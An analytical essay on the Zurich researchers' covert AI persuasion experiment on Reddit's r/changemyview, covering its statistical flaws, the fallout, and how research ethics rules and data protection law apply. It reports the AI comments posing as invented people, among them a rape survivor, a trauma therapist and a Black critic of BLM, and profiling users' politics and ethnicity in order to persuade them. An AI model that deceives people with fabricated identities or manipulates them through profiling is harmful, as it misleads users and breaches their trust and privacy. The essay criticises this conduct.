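Many people on the forum surely put little effort into their comments, which would make the average easy to beat. The percentile ranks address this concern well, because the personalized comments did better than 98% of the experts, who had earned dozens of deltas. But the experts chose which posts to comment on, so the problem with busy posts affects the ranks too.

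Even a better human baseline would not show whether the AI changed minds that would otherwise have stayed the same. A poster who gave a delta to an AI comment after 20 minutes might have given it to a person who made the same point an hour later. The team could have tested this by leaving a random quarter of the posts alone and comparing how many posters in each group gave a delta to anyone. This would have taken almost no extra work and deceived fewer people.

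### The deleted posts

The team commented on 1,061 posts in the period the abstract covers but analyzed only 478. It excluded the other 583 (55%) because the posts had since been deleted.

Randomly assigned groups stay comparable only if people don't drop out for reasons connected with the treatment, and here they quite possibly did. A poster who had just lost an argument in public might delete the post out of embarrassment, while one who had thanked a commenter and awarded a delta might be more inclined to leave it up. The team's own rule for problematic comments could also remove posts from the study, and it depended directly on what the AI had written.

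If the three conditions were equally large, each had about 159 posts after deletions, and the published intervals are about as wide as expected for that size. The three rates then amount to about 29, 27 and 14 deltas, or 70 in total. That is 14.6% of the 478 remaining posts, but only 6.6% of all 1,061 if the deleted posts earned no deltas.

The 6.6% rate resembles an intent-to-treat effect because it includes every post the team commented on, even those that later disappeared. It is also a minimum, since some posters may have awarded a delta before their post disappeared. But comparing it with the human rate of 2.7% could be unfair, because people also comment on posts that later disappear, and the abstract does not specify whether the human rate includes them.

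If the human rate leaves out deleted posts, it needs the same correction. Assuming that the same share of human comments went to deleted posts and earned nothing there, the human rate falls from 2.7% to 1.2%. The AI comments as a whole are then about 5.4 times as successful as human ones, the same as before the correction. If the human rate already includes deleted posts, it stays at 2.7%, and the AI comments are only 2.4 times as successful. In either case, adjusting for the advantages of quick replies and quiet posts would reduce the AI's lead.

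Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, criticize the team for not controlling for deleted posts, trolls or bots, and suggest that some of the posters whom the AI persuaded may have been AI accounts themselves. The team did deal with deleted posts, but its method was flawed. Bots make it less clear how meaningful a delta is, but they don't obviously favor the AI in the comparison, because human commenters would have encountered them too.

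### Why the published counts differ

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The abstract gives a lower count of 1,061 posts because the team was still commenting when it wrote the abstract.

The archive has 1,532 comments from 33 of the 34 accounts, 251 fewer than The Decoder's total. Some are probably missing because the team or Reddit had deleted them, although nobody has published a full explanation of the difference. The archive also covers five subreddits, so a few of its comments may be unrelated to the experiment.

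The larger totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments give a rate of 7.7%, close to the 6.6% for all posts and far from the 14.6% for the posts the team analyzed. If all 1,783 comments had done as well as the 478 in the analysis, the accounts would have collected about 260 deltas, so the comments left out must have done much worse. Some presumably came from shadow-banned accounts, so readers couldn't see or reward them, and others were on posts that were soon deleted. A figure near 7.7% is therefore a better estimate of what such an operation achieves per comment.

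### What a delta measures

Many survey experiments ask participants to rate their views more than once, but a delta records a single moment. Without a rating from before the comment, the size of the change is unknown. The Zurich team also did not check whether anyone still held the new view a week later.

Some of these changes are probably small. In the abstract's example about teachers' pay, the poster gives one delta with thanks for raising factors they had ignored, and another while agreeing that all teachers should earn enough to prevent shortages. The poster doesn't give up the original proposal in either reply. The Next Web describes a user who argued that hospitals should forcibly admit overweight people, as they do people with anorexia. The user gave a delta for a point about medical emergencies that addressed, in their words, "a small part" of their thinking. The forum's guidance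 allows deltas for small changes like these, but on a scale from 0 to 100, either might appear as a few points or not at all.

A delta is also the customary way to thank strangers for long, thoughtful replies, so some deltas mark only trivial concessions. Deltas also miss some real changes, because people can change their minds a little without announcing it. *Change My View?* (2026), which tries to predict which discussions will end in a delta, treats it as an idiosyncratic yes-or-no signal that almost certainly misses smaller shifts. It is hard to tell which error is larger. Both affect human and AI comments alike, so they are a bigger problem for estimating how many minds changed than for comparing the two kinds of comment.

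An 18% delta rate cannot be converted into points on an opinion scale or compared directly with the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The people also differ. The rules of r/changemyview require posters to read and answer their critics, which removes much of the difficulty of reaching people and getting them to engage. The posters in the experiment were not paid and did not know they were in a study, but they were still an attentive audience. Under a news article, the same comment would reach readers who had not asked for anyone's opinion and could scroll past it. Most people who saw the AI comments on r/changemyview were onlookers, and the experiment did not measure whether their views changed.

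### Arguments from people who did not exist

Many of the comments relied on a life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes three accounts, which posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a domestic violence shelter worker who had seen the harm done by setting men against women. The Decoder found another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother when opposing a ban on paid surrogacy.

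Inventing personal experience was a more serious deception than not disclosing that an AI wrote the comment, and it also makes the results harder to interpret. A reasonable person should give some weight to a shelter worker's account of what she sees at work, so a poster who changes their mind because of an invented account has responded sensibly to false evidence. The delta might show that the AI argues well, or only that people believe witnesses. Human users can lie about themselves too, but if most don't, the experiment compared an AI that was free to invent evidence with people who mostly did not. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to forbid personal claims in a random half of the AI's comments.

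Jaidka and Ahmed used the archive to measure how common such claims were. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each comment according to written definitions. It labeled 43% of the comments as claiming an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience like military service, and 65% as appealing to personal experience. Language models also wrote the comments, so if the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of them relied partly on invented experiences. Claims of formal qualifications were rare, at 4%. Three-quarters of the comments cited an outside source, such as a law or a study.

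Some of the labels deserve more trust than others. For the identity labels, Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic errors. For appeals to authority, which include the figure for personal experience, they relied on an earlier validation of the same method on similar material. Their most thorough check was of the labels for faulty reasoning, such as treating one vivid case as proof that something is common, which the model found in 44% of comments. Two people checked 400 of these labels and mostly agreed with the model, although the same 400 cases had helped to improve its instructions. Confirmation bias, here meaning the dismissal of contrary evidence, appeared in 24% of comments, less often than four of the other seven kinds of faulty reasoning, although Jaidka and Ahmed describe it as especially prevalent.

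Their broadest figure, that 67% of comments used identity in some way, includes comments that "target" an identity, and their examples of targeting include passing mentions of teenagers and American tourists. A comment can mention teenagers without exploiting anything about the person it addresses.

Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the AI comments differed sharply from human ones. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counterarguments made no appeal to authority, and those that did relied on experience more often than on outside sources. People also agreed with the other side about as often as they disagreed, while 93% of the AI comments contained disagreement. But the human comments came from other discussions, and Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison within the same ones. The forum's rules probably explain some of the contrast, because a direct reply to a post has to challenge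 the poster, and the AI accounts wrote almost nothing but single comments, presumably direct replies. The rules don't explain the AI comments' heavy use of authority as easily.

The archive does not label comments by condition or model, so nobody outside the team can check whether the invented identities belonged mainly to one condition. The Decoder suggests that they were part of the personalized condition, but some probably came from the others. If each condition produced about a third of the archive, the personalized one accounts for about 510 comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person identities in 657. At least 140 or so would then have come from models given no information about the poster.

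Jaidka and Ahmed also did not examine whether comments with an invented identity earned more deltas than the rest. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because the models may have used personal stories on the topics where people are easiest to persuade. If researchers had the missing labels, they could at least make the comparison within each condition.

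## How the forum, Reddit and the university responded

On March 17, 2025, after collecting their data, the Zurich researchers wrote to tell the moderators of r/changemyview about the experiment. They apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the question was important enough to study "even if it meant disobeying the rules."

The moderators waited almost six weeks to tell the forum's users about the experiment, and in the meantime they complained to the university. They wanted the research to stay unpublished and asked for disciplinary action and a public apology, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. According to Retraction Watch, the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee said that it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate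 because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal.

According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025), in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, that answer led the moderators to go public. They announced the experiment to the forum on Saturday, April 26, with a list of the accounts and examples of their false identities. The post soon had about 1,500 comments. On Monday Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, joined the thread and called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." He wrote that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was contacting the university and the researchers with "formal legal demands."

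Alpert and Adams ask why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain if it could detect the accounts. A Reddit spokesperson partly answered this in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, saying the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. This is consistent with the early shadow bans, but the accounts that escaped those bans kept posting publicly.

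On April 29, the university said the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. By the next day, the researchers had closed public access to their extended abstract. They had at first told the forum that ethical principles guided "every decision" in the study. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and promised never to use the data again. They expressed regret for "the discomfort that the study may have caused" but still maintained that they had acted in good faith.

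The backlash stopped the paper's publication but not the experiment, which had ended before anyone could object, according to the dates Jaidka and Ahmed give. They nonetheless describe the experiment as "halted following ethical backlash".

### What the ethics committee had advised

In April 2024, the Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debates about values. The Reddit experiment was one of four planned studies. The researchers told users that the committee had approved their approach and had accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with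 the platform's rules.

The researchers clearly ignored the advice about rules, since their accounts broke both Reddit's ban on deceptive impersonation and the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. They might say they informed people "as much as possible" by telling the moderators afterward, since the phrase is vague enough to allow that.

The university says that its ethics committees only make non-binding recommendations and that researchers are responsible for their own projects, so "approved" overstates what happened. To follow the platform's rules, the team would have had to label its comments as AI-written or get an exception from the moderators, who say they would have refused. The committee had in effect advised against the experiment as the team ran it.

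The moderators also said that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers later switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. Alpert and Adams repeat the charge. If it is true, the committee never assessed the profiling of users, one of the most criticized parts of the experiment. The charge has some support, because the project's stated subject was value-based debate, yet none of the three conditions in the extended abstract was built around values. But the university has not published the application or the committee's opinion, so outsiders cannot compare the plan with the experiment. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025) found it unclear whether the committee's advice had led the researchers to change anything.

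It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterward, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it while it ran. Yet the university had also confirmed that the principal investigator received a formal warning. These may have been different people, but the university has withheld the names and the department, so there is no way to check.

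### What came of the inquiries

The university promised to investigate in detail and to review how its committees assess research. It also said that the faculty's ethics committee would adopt a stricter process and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. Reddit made legal demands. Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, told Swissinfo in 2025 that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users. She had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to find out whether the university or individual researchers had run the experiment.

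By late 2026, none of these actions had a public outcome. The university had released no findings, and neither side had disclosed what Reddit demanded or whether it got it. The table of contents of the commissioner's annual report, datenschutz.ch's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, has no item on the case, but the report could still cover it under a general heading, so she may not have dropped it. The only sanction on record is the formal warning that the principal investigator received before the experiment became public.

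### The researchers' defense

Few critics denied that the question mattered. Tom Bartlett, who covered the experiment for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that bad actors could use thousands of bots in the same way, and that nobody would have known about this case if the researchers had not revealed it. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that the researchers were right about the challenge AI presents and were probably "well-meaning."

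But an important question justifies an experiment only if the experiment can help answer it. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the study's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics." He did not list its faults there, but the study's flawed comparison between AI and human comments supports his criticism.

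The researchers argued that people must be unaware of the persuasion. That is a good reason not to tell posters in advance, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't tell the moderators, who could have known about the experiment without spoiling it. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares a forum with a school. Researchers who want to study pupils ask the school's administration first, and she would likewise have required the moderators' permission.

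A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's first story wrote that expecting the moderators to refuse is never an acceptable reason for not asking them. The same reader suggested instead asking the forum's users, in general terms, whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The reader thought most users would probably have refused too, but that the team could have tried.

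The researchers also called the setting ethical because the forum's users ask for counterarguments. But the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so those users have reason to expect the arguments to come from people. Another reader explained that the difference matters because an AI's description of life as a single Black parent may be nothing but remixed stereotypes. Users who ask for counterarguments are also not asking for software to guess their ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

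Finally, the researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called the comments "slop" and objected that the review had let through an invented persona, and there were hundreds of other such personas. The reviewers evidently did not consider it harmful to pose as a rape survivor, so they must have been looking for offensive or dangerous content.

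The committee's view that the risks were minimal has a similar weakness. Hurst would call a study low-risk only if its risks are those of daily life, and she thinks this one probably failed that test because one account posed as a trauma therapist. But she concedes that she might not have foreseen such an account if she had reviewed the plan. That is a fair excuse for the committee in April 2024, but a poor one for its reply to the moderators' complaint a year later.

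### The critics, and those who found them excessive

Specialists in online research were unusually harsh. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at Georgia Tech, went further, in a judgment that The Atlantic used as its headline, *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, was more measured, telling Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value but that researchers should involve the communities they study in planning it.

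Some readers of Retraction Watch thought the outrage was overblown. One said that an argument persuades through its words, whoever wrote them, and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. Another thought that users' trust in each other had been "misplaced to begin with", so the experiment had helped them by weakening it. Several said Reddit was already full of bots.

A serious defence of the experiment depends on how many bots were already on the forum, and nobody in this dispute had a reliable count. The right comparison may be with the forum as it would have been without the experiment. The surviving accounts wrote only about one in every 500 comments, so if undisclosed bots were already writing far more than that, the experiment added little deception and gave a useful warning. One reader put bots at 95% of Reddit but gave no evidence. The reader who made the argument most carefully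 pointed out that the researchers would have had to show that the forum was already full of manipulation, which they don't appear to have done. The argument also doesn't justify the profiling, because a forum full of bots gives a research team no extra right to compile guesses about its members.

### Who was harmed

Fiesler wrote that the reaction on the forum was itself evidence of harm. It shows that many users were upset to learn of the experiment. MacGregor, who had given up most other social media because it was hostile, said he felt violated. He had thought of r/changemyview as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas."

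These reactions are weaker evidence of how the study affected the people who had argued with an AI account. The researchers could have tried to write to everyone whose post they had answered. Hurst says a debriefing should explain why researchers did not ask for consent and let people withdraw their data. According to 404 Media, the researchers did not inform the users they experimented on. As a result, there is no systematic evidence for or against lasting distress. The most worrying possibility is that a survivor of abuse confided in an account that had invented the same experience. The loss of privacy is easier to establish because profiling users was part of the study's design, whether or not it distressed anyone.

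The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends independent studies of technology, also raises concerns about the groups whose members the accounts impersonated. 404 Media quotes an account posing as a Black man, which told readers that being Black is an ideal subject for a "victim game." Readers might take that as testimony from a Black person. It is unknown whether such comments changed anyone's opinion of Black people.

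Harm to the forum would mostly be lost trust. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still believe they were talking to humans there, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The forum still had about 1.1 million weekly visitors in March 2026, but people can visit a forum they no longer trust. A better test would be whether posters awarded fewer deltas or accused each other of using AI more often after April 26, 2025. Such a study would need similar forums for comparison, because AI-written text was spreading everywhere and would have made people more suspicious anyway.

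The argument that the experiment damaged later research rests mainly on precedent. The Coalition argues that companies have used earlier scandals as an excuse to restrict research in the public interest. It cites the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's experiment on users' emotions, in which the company altered people's news feeds without telling them. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit improved its tools for detecting fake accounts and the university announced stricter reviews. Both changes may make some studies harder, but the critics wanted closer oversight, so it is odd to count all of this as damage. The moderators said they were still "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers" who approach them first.

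### Whether to publish the results

The moderators argued against publication because a paper would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers", and they wrote that losing it was a reasonable consequence of what the team had done. Losing a paper could well deter academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but it would not deter a propagandist or a company testing its own product. The Coalition believes that companies are probably running many more unethical experiments of this kind with even less oversight, although it offers no evidence for that.

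The committee replied that the findings were too valuable to suppress. Withholding the results would not undo the deception. But the value of the findings was in doubt, and resolving much of that doubt would have required the full data.

The paper was not published, but news outlets repeated its most questionable claim, the extended abstract's figure for how far AI outdid people. Horizons also used the figure to introduce its interview with Hurst. Withholding the paper may discourage other teams from running similar experiments, but the researchers have also promised not to use their data again, so they cannot correct the figure without breaking that promise.

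Reddit removed the AI comments but allowed the moderators to release an archive of them. Jaidka and Ahmed defend using the archive by arguing that they studied only machine-written text and that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk. Their paper is easier to justify than the original, because they deceived nobody and the Zurich team gets no academic credit for the new paper.

The same approach might have worked for the rest of the data. The team could have handed it to independent researchers and given up any claim to authorship. That would have kept most of the deterrent and let others check the results. But unlike the archive, that data also concerns the human posters, so someone would first have had to ask their permission to include them.

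## When research may go ahead without consent or with deception

Ethics committees sometimes let researchers study people without their consent, and more often let them mislead people who have agreed to take part. The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, sets out conditions for both. It applies to research that US federal agencies carry out, fund or otherwise regulate, so it did not bind the Zurich researchers. But its conditions are public and fairly precise, so they are useful for judging the Zurich experiment, whose ethics committee never published its opinion.

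### The US conditions

Under the Common Rule, someone becomes a human subject when a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or altering their surroundings. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines interaction to include any communication. A Reddit user who answers a researcher's comment is therefore a subject, even though the exchange is public. The rule exempts much research that only observes public behavior, but the Zurich team took part in the discussions it studied.

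Subjects normally have to consent in advance. An institutional review board, the American name for an ethics committee, may grant a waiver of consent only if it finds all of the following:

- The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable private information, researchers could not practicably do it with that information in a form that identifies nobody.
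- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Researchers will give subjects further relevant information afterward, whenever that is appropriate.

Risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The definition leaves open whose daily life sets the standard. If it were the subjects' own, researchers could expose people to more harm when their surroundings were already harmful, such as more abuse on an abusive forum. The daily life of an ordinary person in safe surroundings seems a better standard.

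Boards consider a study's importance when they decide whether its risks are reasonable given what might be learned, but importance is not one of the five conditions for a waiver. A study that poses more than minimal risk therefore can't get a waiver, however valuable it is scientifically. Under the rule, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings as a risk, and this excludes the common worry that propagandists will learn from persuasion research.

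Researchers have more room to deceive people who agree to it. The rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who consent beforehand, such as having them play an online game. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. Researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Further conditions protect the data. If researchers mislead participants about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if participants agreed in advance to be misled, which is called authorized deception. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), guidance from a committee that advises the health department, explains that board review would add little protection here, because the risk is low and prior agreement respects people's autonomy.

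Most of the nine-minute chatbot conversations with paid volunteers resemble these examples. A chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory with invented evidence is a harder case. The conversation is harmless only if the correction afterward works, and the exemption does not require a debriefing. An eight-week experiment would be hard to classify as brief.

### Facebook's news feeds and Montana's voters

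Two American experiments strongly influenced how researchers now think about these rules. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread online. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word per thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations.

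Kramer and his co-authors wrote that all users accept Facebook's data use policy when they join, and that this constituted informed consent. That claim is very weak, because nobody had told the users about the experiment, so they could not decline. Accepting a general policy also meets almost none of the Common Rule's requirements for consent, such as an explanation of the study's purpose and a statement that taking part is voluntary. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, decided that its board did not have to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook was not bound by the Common Rule. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and users' inability to opt out.

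The bioethicist Michelle Meyer offered a better defense, arguing that a board could properly have waived consent because the risk was minimal. The tiny effect supports her. But Kramer and his co-authors also argued that tiny effects matter across hundreds of millions of users, and if that makes it beneficial to know about them, it makes any harm matter too.

In the second case, political scientists from Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 Montana voters a mailer in October 2014 that was headed like an official voter information guide and carried the state seal. Small print named the universities. The mailer placed candidates for the state's supreme court, a nonpartisan office, on a scale between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. The researchers wanted to know whether this information would lead more people to vote in these races. After complaints, both universities apologized to the voters,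 and in 2015 Montana's commissioner of political practices found that the universities had broken campaign finance law by failing to register and report their spending.

Reading a leaflet hardly harms anyone, so a board that looked only at risks to each recipient could easily have approved the mailers. The objection was that researchers might change the result of an election, which would affect people who never received a mailer. The five waiver conditions concern only the subjects, so they cover almost none of this kind of harm.

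### What professional codes add

Under principles the American Political Science Association adopted in 2020, researchers who study political processes should consider the wider effects of their work and generally should not compromise the integrity of those processes without the consent of the people directly involved. They should also think carefully about how deception conflicts with participants' autonomy. An AI account that argues about policy on a forum is far less likely to swing an election than 100,000 mailers, but political debate among citizens on a forum is arguably a political process too.

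The American Psychological Association's code has stricter rules on deception. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive anyone about research that they can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported in August that a task force was revising the code after receiving more than 2,650 comments on a draft.

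The Association of Internet Researchers relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. In its 2020 guidelines, it asks researchers to consider how members of an online community expect their words to be used, since people may regard a public page as fairly private. Codes like these bind people mainly through their professions and journals. They would have given the Zurich committee good grounds to object, but no power to stop the experiment.

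### Swiss law and guesses about politics

Switzerland requires binding ethics review mainly for medical research. Under the Human Research Act, a cantonal ethics committee must approve research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. An experiment on whether comments change opinions falls outside the Act, so the Zurich project could go ahead on the advice of a university committee whose recommendations were not binding.

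Data protection law has no such gap. Swiss law and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both give political views special protection. The GDPR also applies to organizations outside the EU that monitor the behavior of people inside it, which plausibly includes a Swiss team profiling Reddit users in Germany. The GDPR generally prohibits using data that reveal political opinions or ethnic origin, with exceptions for explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and research under legal safeguards.

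A user who has written 100 comments about rent, dogs and football has not made public the political leaning that a model infers from them, as they would have by writing "I voted Green". In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly can still count as sensitive, so the rules on sensitive data probably cover this kind of inference. The research exception might still have protected the team, but it requires a basis in law and suitable safeguards, and the university has published no analysis of either.

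### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation and deception by AI. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, so it overlapped with the last weeks of the Zurich experiment. It would not cover changing someone's view on teachers' pay, because it applies only when the AI substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

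Since August 2, 2026, a newer disclosure duty has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list social media bots among the systems covered, and even a single exchange triggers the duty. The duty does not apply to AI text that a person properly reviews and sends as the main participant in the conversation. The Zurich team's review would probably not have qualified for this exception, because software posted the comments and the reviewer sometimes read them only afterward.

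However, the Act does not apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, an exclusion that a company could not claim if it also wanted to improve its product. As an example of excluded research, the guidelines describe an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, in which researchers need not disclose the AI. That is close to what the Zurich team did, so a similar experiment today might not break the Act's disclosure rule. Ethical standards and data protection law would still apply. The guidelines also describe a separate exclusion for testing AI before its release, which does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It is unsettled how the two exclusions would apply to an experiment on a live forum, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

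An amending law that took effect in late July 2026 delayed some of the Act's duties. It did not delay the duty to disclose chatbots, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output as AI-made in a machine-readable way, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. The longest relevant delay is for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to influence how people vote. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems of this type.

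### The Zurich experiment under the US conditions

By the standards of the Common Rule, the experiment should not have gone ahead as the team ran it, although a milder version might have. The exemption for benign interventions would not have covered it because the participants had not agreed to take part, so the team would have needed a waiver of consent.

The team could argue that the risk was low because posters on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, one more counterargument is ordinary there, and a team member read every comment. This argument is persuasive for a comment about zoning law, but not for accounts that posed as a rape survivor or a trauma therapist. Hurst, too, doubted that such a study was low-risk. Reddit also accepted users as young as 13, and the team could not know which posters were children. The team could have avoided most of this risk by instructing its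 models not to invent personal histories.

Its case on practicability is better. A poster who expects an AI to reply will probably read every comment with suspicion, and the experiment then measures something else. The team did not test how large that difference is. It could also have used authorized deception, inviting users to join a study in which some replies to their posts over the next six months might not be what they seemed. Those who agreed would still not have known which replies came from an AI. The results would have been less representative without the users who declined, and other readers would not have consented. But the condition is whether researchers could do the study at all, and a less representative study may still answer the question.

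The requirement about identifiable information matters little here. Reddit posts are public, so the team could argue that it used no private information in the Common Rule's sense. Even if a board disagreed, the generic condition would meet the requirement because the models were given only the post. The personalized condition needed a user's history, but not the username. The rule barely addresses the most intrusive step, which was using software to guess people's ethnicity and politics from their public remarks.

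A board could consider that step under the rights and welfare condition instead. The team could argue that no poster lost money or a service and that all could ignore the comment. But people have legal rights over their personal data, and the Common Rule does not override foreign laws that give subjects extra protection. If the profiling broke Swiss or EU law, the personalized third of the experiment fails this condition. It is more debatable whether a forum's ban on undisclosed AI also gives its users a right, though they had at least relied on the ban when they decided to post.

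### Whether "impracticable" can mean "people would refuse"

The moderators say they would have refused permission, and many users probably would have too. The Common Rule does not define "practicably", and one can reasonably argue that widespread refusal can make a study impracticable. A study of old medical records, for example, may become worthless if the patients who agree differ from those who don't, and boards do waive consent for such studies. But many of the patients missing from those studies have moved, died or ignored a letter rather than refused, and the research does not try to change their opinions.

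In its 2020 principles, the American Political Science Association holds that researchers have more reason to ask for consent when they can plausibly expect people to say no. This seems right, because if expected refusal were enough by itself to justify a waiver, boards could waive consent exactly when people most wanted to withhold it. Expected refusal is a reason to redesign the study, although researchers do have a reason to request a waiver when asking for consent would ruin the measurement.

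Asking for consent might both spoil the experiment and lead people to refuse, so the two problems can be hard to separate. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a guide to deception in research, describes a way to find out how people would answer without spoiling the experiment. Researchers describe the full study, including the deception, to a separate group and ask whether they would take part. If more than perhaps 5% would refuse, the researchers should not proceed with that design.

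Hypothetical answers are imperfect, and the 5% threshold is arbitrary. The Zurich team had commented on 1,061 posts when it wrote its abstract. If each post came from a different person, a 5% refusal rate would still mean deceiving about 53 people who would have said no. But a survey of a few hundred forum users would have been cheap and would have given the committee some evidence of how users felt about the design.

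### Debriefing a forum

The experiment most clearly fails the condition on informing people afterward. The team could argue that it told the moderators, who then told everyone, and that the rule requires informing people only "whenever appropriate". But informing people was appropriate here, and writing to the posters in the archive's 1,515 discussions would have taken a few days at most.

Debriefing would not have reached everyone. People use Reddit under pseudonyms, abandon accounts and create new ones for a single embarrassing post, and a message from an unknown researcher looks much like a scam. The news might also hurt some recipients. An abuse survivor who had confided in a supposed fellow survivor would learn that this person never existed. The psychologists' code allows researchers to delay or withhold information for humane reasons if they take steps to reduce the harm, but that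 can hardly justify withholding it from people who discussed mundane topics such as parking fees.

Letting people withdraw their data can also bias the results. Posters who had given a delta to an AI might be more embarrassed than those who had dismissed it, and so more likely to withdraw, which would make the AI look less persuasive than it was. Researchers should accept this problem, and they can limit it by reporting how many people withdrew from each condition.

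The readers who never commented are the hardest to debrief. They appear on no public list, and they don't count as human subjects under the Common Rule because the team obtained no information about them. Yet some may have believed an invented fact or formed a false impression of what rape survivors think. The best remedy would probably have been to add a notice and a correction of anything false to each comment, and to pin an announcement at the top of the forum. Even that would have reached only readers who came back. Reddit's removal of the comments protected new readers, but it prevented returning readers from finding a correction where they had read the claim.

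### A proposal borrowed from infection trials

Some researchers think experiments like this need their own framework. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social challenge study" for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to a risk such as deception or misinformation. Its model is the medical challenge trial, in which doctors infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. They use the lowest dose that works, monitor the volunteers, protect third parties and show that no other method would do.

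Exposure to harmful material can usefully be compared to a dose. Sen and colleagues argue that researchers should control how often, how long and how intensely people see such material, since one mild falsehood is very different from repeated, emotionally charged lies. They also cite a survey experiment by Clifford and Sullivan (2023), in which asking people about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when people could choose between the conspiracy and another explanation. So even ordinary surveys carry some risk, but a small change in design can remove much of it.

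By this standard, the Zurich team gave each poster a low dose, usually one comment, but some of the comments were emotionally charged lies, and anyone could read them. Sen and colleagues use the experiment as an example, but they wrongly describe it as a month of posting in 404 threads. It lasted about four months and reached far more discussions.

Their demand for community engagement is the easiest to apply. When researchers cannot get individual consent, they should seek approval from the platform or its moderators, and the Zurich team asked neither. But moderators are unelected volunteers who may not speak for millions of users, and Sen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say who represents a community. They suggest public notices and a way to opt out, which would have suited this forum. The moderators could have announced that some comments over the coming months would come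 from a study, without revealing which. This might have made users suspicious of each other, but they would have known why and could have stayed away.

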